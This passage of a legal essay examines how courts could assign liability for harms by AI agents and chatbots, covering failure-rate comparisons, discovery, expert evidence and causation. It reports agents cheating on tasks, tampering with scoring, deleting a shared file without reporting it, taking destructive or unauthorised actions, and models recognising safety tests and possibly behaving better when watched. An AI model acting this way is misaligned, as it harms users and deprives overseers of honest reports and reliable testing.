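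The case for strict liability is stronger when a developer tests how well its own agents can hack. Few companies do this, the danger is obvious, and the agents stay under the developer's control, much as explosives stay under a blasting crew's control. An outsider whose computers the agents attack has gained nothing from the test and could not have prevented the attack. The developer could answer that negligence is enough because a properly sealed test is safe, but it seems fairer to make the developer pay than to make the outsider prove how the test should have been sealed. Negligence is the better rule for chatbots and office agents, because their benefits are spread widely and the user's own choices often matter.

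### Congress and the American Law Institute

Congress could settle some of these questions nationally. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the bill would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. It expressly classes these systems as products, so courts hearing claims under the act would not have to decide whether ChatGPT is one.

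Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, sometimes without proof of fault. Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act would override state law only where the two conflict, so it would not give companies the broad protection from state suits that many of them want. The last step PolicySoup lists is the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee.

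Judges may get help sooner from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its summaries of tort law, called Restatements, have shaped many of the rules on negligence and defective products. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads its project on civil liability for AI, which began in 2024. Any principles its members approve will not bind courts, but judges often adopt the Institute's work when they have few precedents of their own.

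## Comparing how often AI systems misbehave

Hand's formula requires a probability, which an expert could estimate by running the system many times and counting the failures. For example, the expert could give an accounting agent 500 file-clearing jobs on copies of real servers and record how often it deletes something it should have kept. Of the candidate standards, this is the closest to the efficiency gap and the ensembles in the gerrymandering cases, because it gives the court a number that both sides can check.

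A court can learn little from an error rate until it compares the rate with a baseline. A firm may be better off with an agent that wrongly deletes files in 4% of jobs if its clerks make the same mistake in 6%. The baseline could also be the way the same system treats other people, or the failure rate of a competing system.

### Human drivers

Governments have counted car crashes for decades, so driving offers the best human baseline. Waymo runs driverless taxis and must report their crashes to a federal regulator. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares those reports with human crashes in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with other vehicles in which someone reported an injury (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection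 crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). The paper compared eleven types of crash and found none that was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced two claims for bodily injury and nine for property damage. Human drivers would have faced about 26 bodily injury claims and 78 property damage claims over the same distance. Liability claims are closer than crash counts to what a court needs, because they leave out most crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

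Waymo's staff wrote the first study and helped write the second. Human crash figures also need to be adjusted upward, since the federal regulator estimates that nearly a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. An injured pedestrian's expert could challenge that adjustment, but without it a 96% reduction would still be about 94%.

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. By the same arithmetic, a system that never fails in *n* runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. An agent that completes 500 jobs without a mistake might therefore still have a failure rate of 0.6%.

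Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable driver would have done. The average human crash rate, even if measured perfectly, would be the wrong baseline because it includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or texting. In Britain, Parliament set a higher baseline in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers must consider those principles when deciding which vehicles to authorise. The wording closely follows British criminal law, which defines careless driving as falling below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver.

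But no crash database lists careful and competent drivers separately. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) tried to get round this by simulating a driver who is sober and always watching the road. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona and put the simulated driver, and then Waymo's software, in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The simulated driver avoided 10 of the 16 collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). That is a difference of only two collisions, and Waymo had built the simulated driver too. The method is still promising, since a court could have a neutral expert build the simulated driver.

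For most other work, nobody has kept count of human errors. There is no national record, for example, of how often clerks delete the only copy of a client's file. A plaintiff could pay 20 clerks to do the same 500 jobs as the agent, but the two sides would argue about whether those clerks were typical and how closely someone was watching them.

### Applicants for the same job

Employment law compares groups of people instead. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule. They would generally treat a hiring test as suspect if any race, sex or ethnic group passed it at less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

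Suppose a screening program passes 200 of 500 men, or 40%, and 150 of 500 women, or 30%. The women's pass rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. The employer can still defend the program by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the women can win if they identify another program that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer of them.

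The agencies never meant the 80% figure to be rigid. If four of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is again 75%, but one more woman passing would raise it to 100%. The result also depends on which outcome the expert counts. An agent that fails at 4% of jobs for women and 1% for men fails women four times as often. But its success rates are 96% and 99%, a ratio of 97%, which would easily pass. A court that borrowed the four-fifths rule for AI errors would need to be careful about which outcome it compared, because most systems succeed most of the time.

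*Mobley v. Workday* applies this kind of comparison to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023.

Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers did the hiring. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. The remaining claims concern the software's effects, so Mobley does not need to prove intent.

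In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's system since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin found that these applicants had enough in common to sue together, but she did not decide whether the software put them at a disadvantage.

Mobley's lawyers will have to do more than compare two pass rates, because the 1978 guidelines do not cover age and older applicants may apply for different jobs than younger ones. An expert has to compare people with similar qualifications who wanted similar positions. Federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have also held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not applicants, sue over a rule's unequal effects, though those rulings do not bind a court in California.

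Political support for such claims has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give them low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue over race and sex, because Congress wrote this kind of claim into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a yearly audit of automated hiring tools, with the ratio for each group, but it set no minimum ratio. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18.

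Comparing how an AI system treats different groups suits discrimination claims because unequal treatment is the wrong itself. The comparison is of little use for other harms. An agent that deleted men's and women's tax records equally often would show no disparity, however many records it deleted.

### Rival systems

The third comparison, with other AI systems doing the same tasks, has the most data. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One test in the tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

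Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, each cheated in 4.1%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the lowest rates is uncertain, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

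A lawyer suing over something Gemini 3.8 Flash did would argue that a much safer design was possible, since rivals were selling one. Google could answer that its Flash models are meant to be fast and cheap, and that a plaintiff has to show the lower rate of misbehavior was achievable at a similar price. The comparison is more convincing when the products compete for the same customers.

Developers seem to have some control over how often their models cheat. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the UK government, found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training is the cause, according to CyberScoop. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that cheating is an unavoidable result of making a model more capable.

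Comparing a system with its rivals fails as a standard if the whole industry performs badly. AISI tested models on hacking exercises and counted any action outside the rules as cheating. In 475 runs per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A company whose agent cheated in 12% of runs would look ordinary in that group. Hand saw the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, where he wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting precautions.

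### Twenty failures against five

Suppose the client whose tax records were deleted sues the agent's developer for a design defect. Her expert runs the agent on 500 file-clearing jobs, and in 20 of them it deletes something it should have kept. The expert then runs an alternative version that must check for another copy before deleting anything. That version fails in 5 of 500 jobs, so the failure rates are 4% and 1%, a difference of 3 percentage points.

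Chance accounts for some of any such difference. The usual formula for its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary if the expert repeated the test, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500 + 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under one percentage point. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 3 gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 4.9 points. Since zero lies well outside it, the alternative is very probably safer on these jobs. A smaller test with the same failure rates would have shown much less:

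| Runs of each version | Failures, version sold | Failures, alternative | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | −1.3 to 7.3 points |
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 1.1 to 4.9 points |
| 5,000 | 200 | 50 | 2.4 to 3.6 points |

The formula assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence. If the expert used 50 different jobs and ran each one ten times, all 20 failures might come from two unusual jobs. The test would then provide good evidence about those two jobs but little about the other 48. A careful expert would use many different jobs and report the failures for each.

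She should also count how much work each version completes, because an agent that refuses every request will never delete the wrong file. If the version sold finished 480 jobs and the alternative finished only 300, the developer could fairly say that the alternative was safer mainly because it did less.

Testing two versions of an agent resembles comparing an election map with an ensemble of other maps, though no court seems to have drawn the parallel. Both versions get the same files and instructions, so the difficulty of the job cannot explain why one fails more often, just as geography could not explain why North Carolina's map was more partisan than Chen's.

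The ensemble is stronger evidence in one way, because it contained thousands of alternatives, whereas the expert has compared the agent with just one other design. To copy Chen's method, she would have to train thousands of different models for the same purpose, which nobody could afford. Gray Swan's 20 models are a rough substitute, but their developers built them with different budgets and for different uses.

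### Who chooses the tasks

A court could take the baseline for such a test from existing negligence, design-defect or discrimination law. But none of these areas of law has a rule for which 500 jobs the expert should use, and that choice can determine who wins.

The wording of the instructions can change how often AI models misbehave. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Models cheated in 33% of runs with the basic instructions and 8.5% with instructions that listed in detail what they must not do and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. A developer's expert and a plaintiff's expert could therefore both test honestly and report very different rates for the same model.

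How often a system misbehaves also depends on how hard its tasks are. In the experiments in *principled interpretability of reward hacking*, older models played noughts and crosses and chess against a computer, and they cheated less when they had a workable honest option. An expert who wants a high rate of misbehaviour can therefore set nearly impossible tasks, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion, though for a different purpose.

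Measuring a different kind of misbehaviour can reverse the ranking. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A company facing a lawsuit would prefer to cite the test on which its models do well.

Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private testing to AI developers and is working on a dozen more tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. None of this makes its figures wrong, but the other side in court would be entitled to question how Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and could hardly do that properly without seeing them. A judge could let the experts see the questions under an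 order to keep them secret.

In the Utah redistricting case, Judge Gibson had criteria that voters had ranked. For an AI agent, the best substitute is probably a random sample of the jobs that customers gave it. Neither side can easily bias such a sample, and it reflects what the developer was selling the agent to do. The developer would have to remove private information first. If the experts still disagreed, each could run the other's tasks, and the judge could see whether the result stayed the same.

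### How large a difference is too large

Courts already have a rough test for whether a difference is real. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about the hiring of Black teachers, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on chance as the explanation. The gap between 20 failures and 5 is about three standard deviations.

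A real difference may still be too small to matter. With ten million runs, an expert could prove that one agent fails in 1.00% of jobs and another in 1.02%, but no jury should call the second one defective for that reason alone. Roberts's question, "How much is too much?", applies here too.

Some rules and proposals express acceptable risk as a number. A 2022 European Union regulation on automated cars gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, while American drivers cause roughly one per 80 million. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI, proposed in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that an automated car should count as reasonably safe if testing shows it to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Under Britain's 2024 Act, which sets no number,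 a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is "acceptably low".

A judge in an ordinary damages case cannot derive a "twice as safe" threshold from negligence law, but she may not need one, because the jury in a design-defect case asks whether the alternative design was worth its cost. In the example, the safer version's check would prevent about 30 wrongful deletions in every 1,000 jobs. If each deletion costs a client $2,000 on average, the check is worth up to $60 a job, so it easily passes if it adds only a few cents to each job. At the low end of the confidence interval, a reduction of 1.1 percentage points, it would still be worth $22 a job.

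This makes close cases less worrying than they were in *Rucho*. Judges of different parties may disagree about whether $60 is a fair price for a check, but they are unlikely to split along party lines over a price of a few cents.

### From the test to ordinary use

Waymo's figures come from carrying passengers on real streets, but most figures for AI agents come from simulations. Customers may give an agent easier or messier jobs than an expert would give it in a simulation.

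User reports alone cannot show how often AI systems misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorised access. An AI model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified the events. More importantly, the collection lacks the total number of jobs users gave the agents. The 622 destructive actions would be about one in 1,600 jobs if the total were a million, but one in 1.6 million if it were a billion. The collection can still show that a type of failure happens and that a developer could have learned of it.

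Developers are better placed to measure how often their systems misbehave because they have records of both the failures and the jobs. A count from OpenAI's logs of how often its agents tried to leave their assigned environment in a month of ordinary work would usually be more useful to a jury than a simulation. A company that kept no such count might have to explain why a careful developer would not have kept one.

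Another problem with simulated tests is that the model may recognise that it is in one. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

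The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in those runs, since a model might consider the possibility, dismiss it and carry on as usual. If suspicion does change its behaviour, it might follow the rules more closely because it expects someone to check, and the test would then make it look safer than it is. It might also take more risks because it assumes that the files are fake and nobody will lose anything.

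Comparisons between models are affected most when a model can tell that it is being tested. In the example, the alternative version failed 5 times and the version sold failed 20 times, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the alternative was only better at spotting the test, that difference could disappear once customers started using it. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it measures only the effect of chance.

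Courts have already dealt with a product that behaved better in tests than in ordinary use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, which made the deception easy to prove. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a plaintiff could not infer fraud just because a model recognises them. But investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and an expert can similarly measure how an AI system behaves in ordinary use.

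She could build the test from recorded jobs, with consistent data and realistic replies from the software the agent uses, since inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. She could then compare failure rates between runs where the model mentioned a test and runs where it didn't. That might not be enough with a model like Mythos 5.2. If it considered the possibility of a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs would be left, and a model that failed in none of those could still fail about 14% of the time. The written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

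A court should therefore give a good test result less weight when the model probably recognised the test, unless records of ordinary use support the result. A bad result need not lose weight for this reason, because a developer has little reason to expect an agent to behave better in private if it breaks the rules when it suspects that someone is watching.

### One act and an average

Even a reliable failure rate may not show whether an AI system behaved wrongly in a particular case. In the first months of the 2025 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled the software that December. Its cars still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a good safety record doesn't make it legal for a driver to pass a stopped school bus.

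A surgeon may lose more patients than her colleagues and still have treated a particular patient with perfect care. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove that a person was careless on one day by showing that she was careless on others, because they fear jurors would punish her for her reputation.

The importance of an AI system's failure rate depends on what the plaintiff says the company did wrong. If she says the developer should have sold a safer version, the failure rates of the two versions are central to her case, because the choice between them affected every customer. Whether the safer version would have prevented her own loss is a separate question of causation. An agent's failure rate is also central if a state attorney general alleges that a company called the agent reliable when the company's own tests showed otherwise.

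The rate matters much less if the complaint is about what the agent did in one job. Suppose the firm's manager had told the agent in writing to leave the client's folder alone, and the agent deleted it. The developer might prove that its agents ignore such an instruction only once in 100,000 jobs, and that careful clerks do so ten times as often. A jury could take this as evidence that the developer had built the agent carefully. But the deletion would still breach the instruction, and if the firm had promised the client that nobody would touch the folder, it would still have broken that promise.

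## Proving what the system did and what caused the harm

To win her claim that the agent broke an instruction, the client has to prove that the manager gave the instruction, that the agent rather than an employee deleted the folder, and that the deletion caused her loss. Most of the records she needs are on other people's computers, and some may disappear within weeks.

### Getting the logs

A useful log would contain the manager's instruction, any hidden instructions the software house had added, each step the model proposed and each command the software ran. Usually no single company has all of this. The accounting firm's server may show that a particular account deleted the folder at 2:14 p.m., but if the agent was using an employee's account, that entry can't show whether the agent or the employee did it. The software house may have the commands, and the developer may have the model's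 input and output. Some developers delete business customers' text within 30 days.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery and can subpoena outsiders. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the client's lawyer should write to all three companies immediately to warn them of one. If a company carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company.

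Judges have ordered disclosure on a large scale. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identifying details removed. The trial judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Conversations are harder to get when the user went on to hurt other people, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their users' messages. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the shooting. OpenAI asked Jacqueline Corley, the American judge in charge of the federal cases, to keep the chat excerpts in the complaints secret, citing that statute, privacy and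 the police investigation. Corley ruled in early December that most of the excerpts could be public and noted that no Canadian authority had asked for secrecy, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Which version was it?

A product's name does not identify which version of a system the plaintiff used, because a developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or the filters that check messages without changing the name. An update that made GPT-4o flatter users lasted only days in April 2025, so an expert who tested "GPT-4o" a month later would have tested a different version.

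The two sides in the Tumbler Ridge suits disagree about the effect of a ChatGPT update. The plaintiffs say that changes in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after receiving several safety messages, she complained that the new model was bad and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家. Both accounts could be true, since an update can make a model more permissive with some requests and stricter with others. An expert could send her messages to the versions from before and after the update and count the harmful answers, but only if OpenAI still has both versions.

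Keeping an old model costs little. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers adjusted in training) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A judge who orders a developer to preserve a model should also require it to keep the model's instructions, filters and connected software, because the weights alone would not reproduce the product.

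### Running the event again

Because an AI model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, the client's expert should restore a copy of the files, give the agent the same instructions and repeat the job many times.

If the agent deletes the protected folder in 60 of 200 reruns, the deletion was a fairly ordinary result of that setup. If it never deletes the folder in 200 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the reruns would not prove the log wrong. The log is the main evidence of what happened, and the reruns help explain it.

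The expert can also change one thing at a time. If the deletions fall from 60 to 6 when she removes the software house's hidden instructions, those instructions are probably a large part of the cause, and the client may have sued the wrong company. Nobody can test a clerk this way, because the clerk would remember the first occasion, so in this respect a court can find out more about an agent's mistake than about a person's.

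This works best when the agent worked alone on files that someone can restore. The Hugging Face intrusion involved many agents exchanging messages while they attacked a live system. An expert could rebuild parts of it but could not recreate the whole event with much confidence.

### Expert evidence under Rule 702

Few jurors could interpret these reruns without an expert's help. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rulemakers added the words "more likely than not" in 2023. Many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury, as the federal judge Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

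The rule builds on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their sons' birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is sound before the jury hears the testimony. It suggested asking whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

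The 500-run comparison of two agents should do well on most of these questions. The expert can state its margin of error, and the developer can repeat the test if she shares her files and code. She should write down her procedure before the first run so that nobody can accuse her of stopping when she liked the result. Developers evaluate their own models by counting failures over many runs, so they can hardly call the method unscientific. Their better objection is that her 500 jobs did not resemble the client's.

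An expert who says she can read the model's reasons from its internal workings will have more trouble. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, and can sometimes change its behaviour by altering those patterns, but they have no agreed error rate for explaining a single decision. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record of why it acted.

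State courts have their own rules for expert testimony. In California, where many of the OpenAI suits are, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. Hurwitz and Lu found that disputes over technical standards often depend on whether the evidence would help jurors or mislead them. They expect much of the argument over AI standards to be about experts too.

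### When an AI system gives the opinion

Suppose the client's lawyer has a paralegal paste 40,000 lines of logs into a chatbot, and the output is that the agent deleted the folder. An expert who relied on that output would have to show under Rule 702 that the tool was reliable. If the paralegal simply reads it to the jury, Rule 702 may not apply. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

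Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Furman reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and that some saw no current problem to solve. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026).

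In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for now and rewrote the draft. The new version covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The side using the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice.

Neither draft would exclude an ordinary log entry recording that the agent ran a delete command, because the client would be using it to prove an act, not as an expert opinion. It is less clear whether either draft would exclude the agent's own explanation of the deletion.

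The proposed federal rule, FRE 707, may never take effect. In May, Bloomberg Law estimated that any version was more than three years away (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360 (*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*). Utah's legislature has gone ahead with its own Rule 707, although the state's rules committee had preferred to wait for the federal one (Utah Courts, *URE Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, 2026).

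### Would a safer version have saved the records?

The client still has to connect the design to her loss. In the 500-run test, the agent on sale wrongly deleted files in 4% of jobs and the version with an extra check did so in 1%. If 1,000 clients had jobs like hers, about 40 would lose files with the first version and 10 with the second. The share of losses attributable to the design is therefore

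(4% − 1%) ÷ 4% = 75%.

A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so a 75% probability is enough. If a design more than doubles the failure rate, the probability that it caused a given failure is above 50%. An appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995, after *Daubert* was sent back to it. The families lost partly because none of their experts could show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

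The 75% figure assumes that the test jobs resemble the client's, that the agents behave in the test as they do at work, and that the developer could have sold the safer version. If all that holds, 75% is a minimum, because even if the safer version's 10 failures would all have hit clients among the original 40, the other 30 would have been spared.

The two failure rates are also estimates. With 500 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the attributable share is about 34% to 91%. The client doesn't need 95% confidence to win a civil case, but the developer's lawyer would certainly point out that the interval includes values below half. With 5,000 runs and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 66% and 82%.

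Some judges distrust statistical proof even when the numbers are strong. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night. Her main evidence against the defendant was that it ran the only authorised bus line on that street. The highest court of Massachusetts held that favourable odds were not enough, because the bus might have belonged to someone else. New Jersey's highest court was more flexible about medical statistics in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), treating a doubled risk as one piece of evidence of causation among others rather than as the deciding test.

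The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used an imaginary rodeo to explain the discomfort. There are 1,000 spectators, but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator probably sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to make him pay on that basis alone, since the same evidence would justify charging all 499 who bought tickets.

The 50% threshold also produces odd results across many cases. If the probability that the design caused each loss is 75%, the developer pays all 40 clients, although 10 would have lost their files anyway. If the design had raised the failure rate from 1% to only 1.8%, the developer would pay nothing, although the design would have caused about 44% of the losses. Some scholars would instead have the defendant pay each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant was responsible.

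The client can avoid much of this dispute by rerunning her own job, because the evidence then concerns her files and instructions instead of the average customer's. If the version on sale deletes her folder in 60 of 200 reruns and the safer version deletes it in 4 of 200, the attributable share for her job is about 93%.

### When a person makes the last choice

An expert can rerun a chatbot's side of a conversation, but she can't reproduce how the user would have responded. In the suicide and shooting cases, a person decided what to do after reading ChatGPT's answers. California's section 1714.46 stops a company from blaming its AI for the harm, but the company can still argue that the person's decision caused it.

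Courts traditionally treated suicide or a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which ends the responsibility of anyone who was merely careless earlier. Many courts now ask instead whether the later act was one of the dangers that made the earlier conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's highest court held the station liable because reckless driving was the obvious danger of the contest.

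This reasoning helps the families in *Raine* and *Garcia*. They say the companies failed to protect suicidal children, so each child's suicide was the harm the missing precautions should have prevented. The companies can still argue that the child would have died anyway. It would be unethical to test that by giving suicidal people chatbots with and without the precautions, so jurors would have to rely on the conversations, their timing and what else was happening in the child's life.

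Shootings are harder for plaintiffs. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), families blamed video games and other media for a school shooting in Kentucky. A federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because it thought the gunman's decision to kill broke the causal link between the media and the deaths. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI makes no such concession, but a chatbot can answer one user's questions more closely than a book can.

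Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, in the Florida State University shooting. State authorities say ChatGPT told the gunman which times and places on campus would produce the most victims, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The complaint cites more than 16,000 interactions over about 18 months, but FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* says it is unclear how much any answer influenced the gunman.

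OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. This argument is mainly about duty, but it also bears on causation, because the shooter's choice is more likely to break the causal connection if OpenAI could not have foreseen it. Joshi's lawyers answer that ChatGPT could recall his earlier conversations, which together pointed to a plan that might involve his university, CyberScoop reports. They also call its responses the "foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged, according to News From The States. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent.

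Joshi would need different evidence for each thing she says OpenAI should have done. If she argues that it should have refused his questions, she has to show that he could not easily have found the same answers with a search engine. If she argues that it should have called the police, she has to show that they would probably have stopped him. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have better evidence of what OpenAI knew. It banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she described gun violence, and its staff discussed calling the police but decided against it. Like Joshi, these plaintiffs must still show what the police would have done with a warning, in their case one given eight months before the attack.

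OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those counts are good evidence that its safeguards often worked, but a jury could not learn from them what ChatGPT said when it did answer. The refusals also make it harder for OpenAI to say that it had no sign of danger.

If a Florida case against OpenAI reaches damages, the company may not be able to divide them as Tesla did. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, the Florida Supreme Court held that a negligent defendant could not reduce its share of the damages by assigning part of the fault to the gunman.

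### The European Union's answer

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove.

A European claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs can usually demand more documents, but European claimants are better off if the company refuses, because the court must then presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind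 of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

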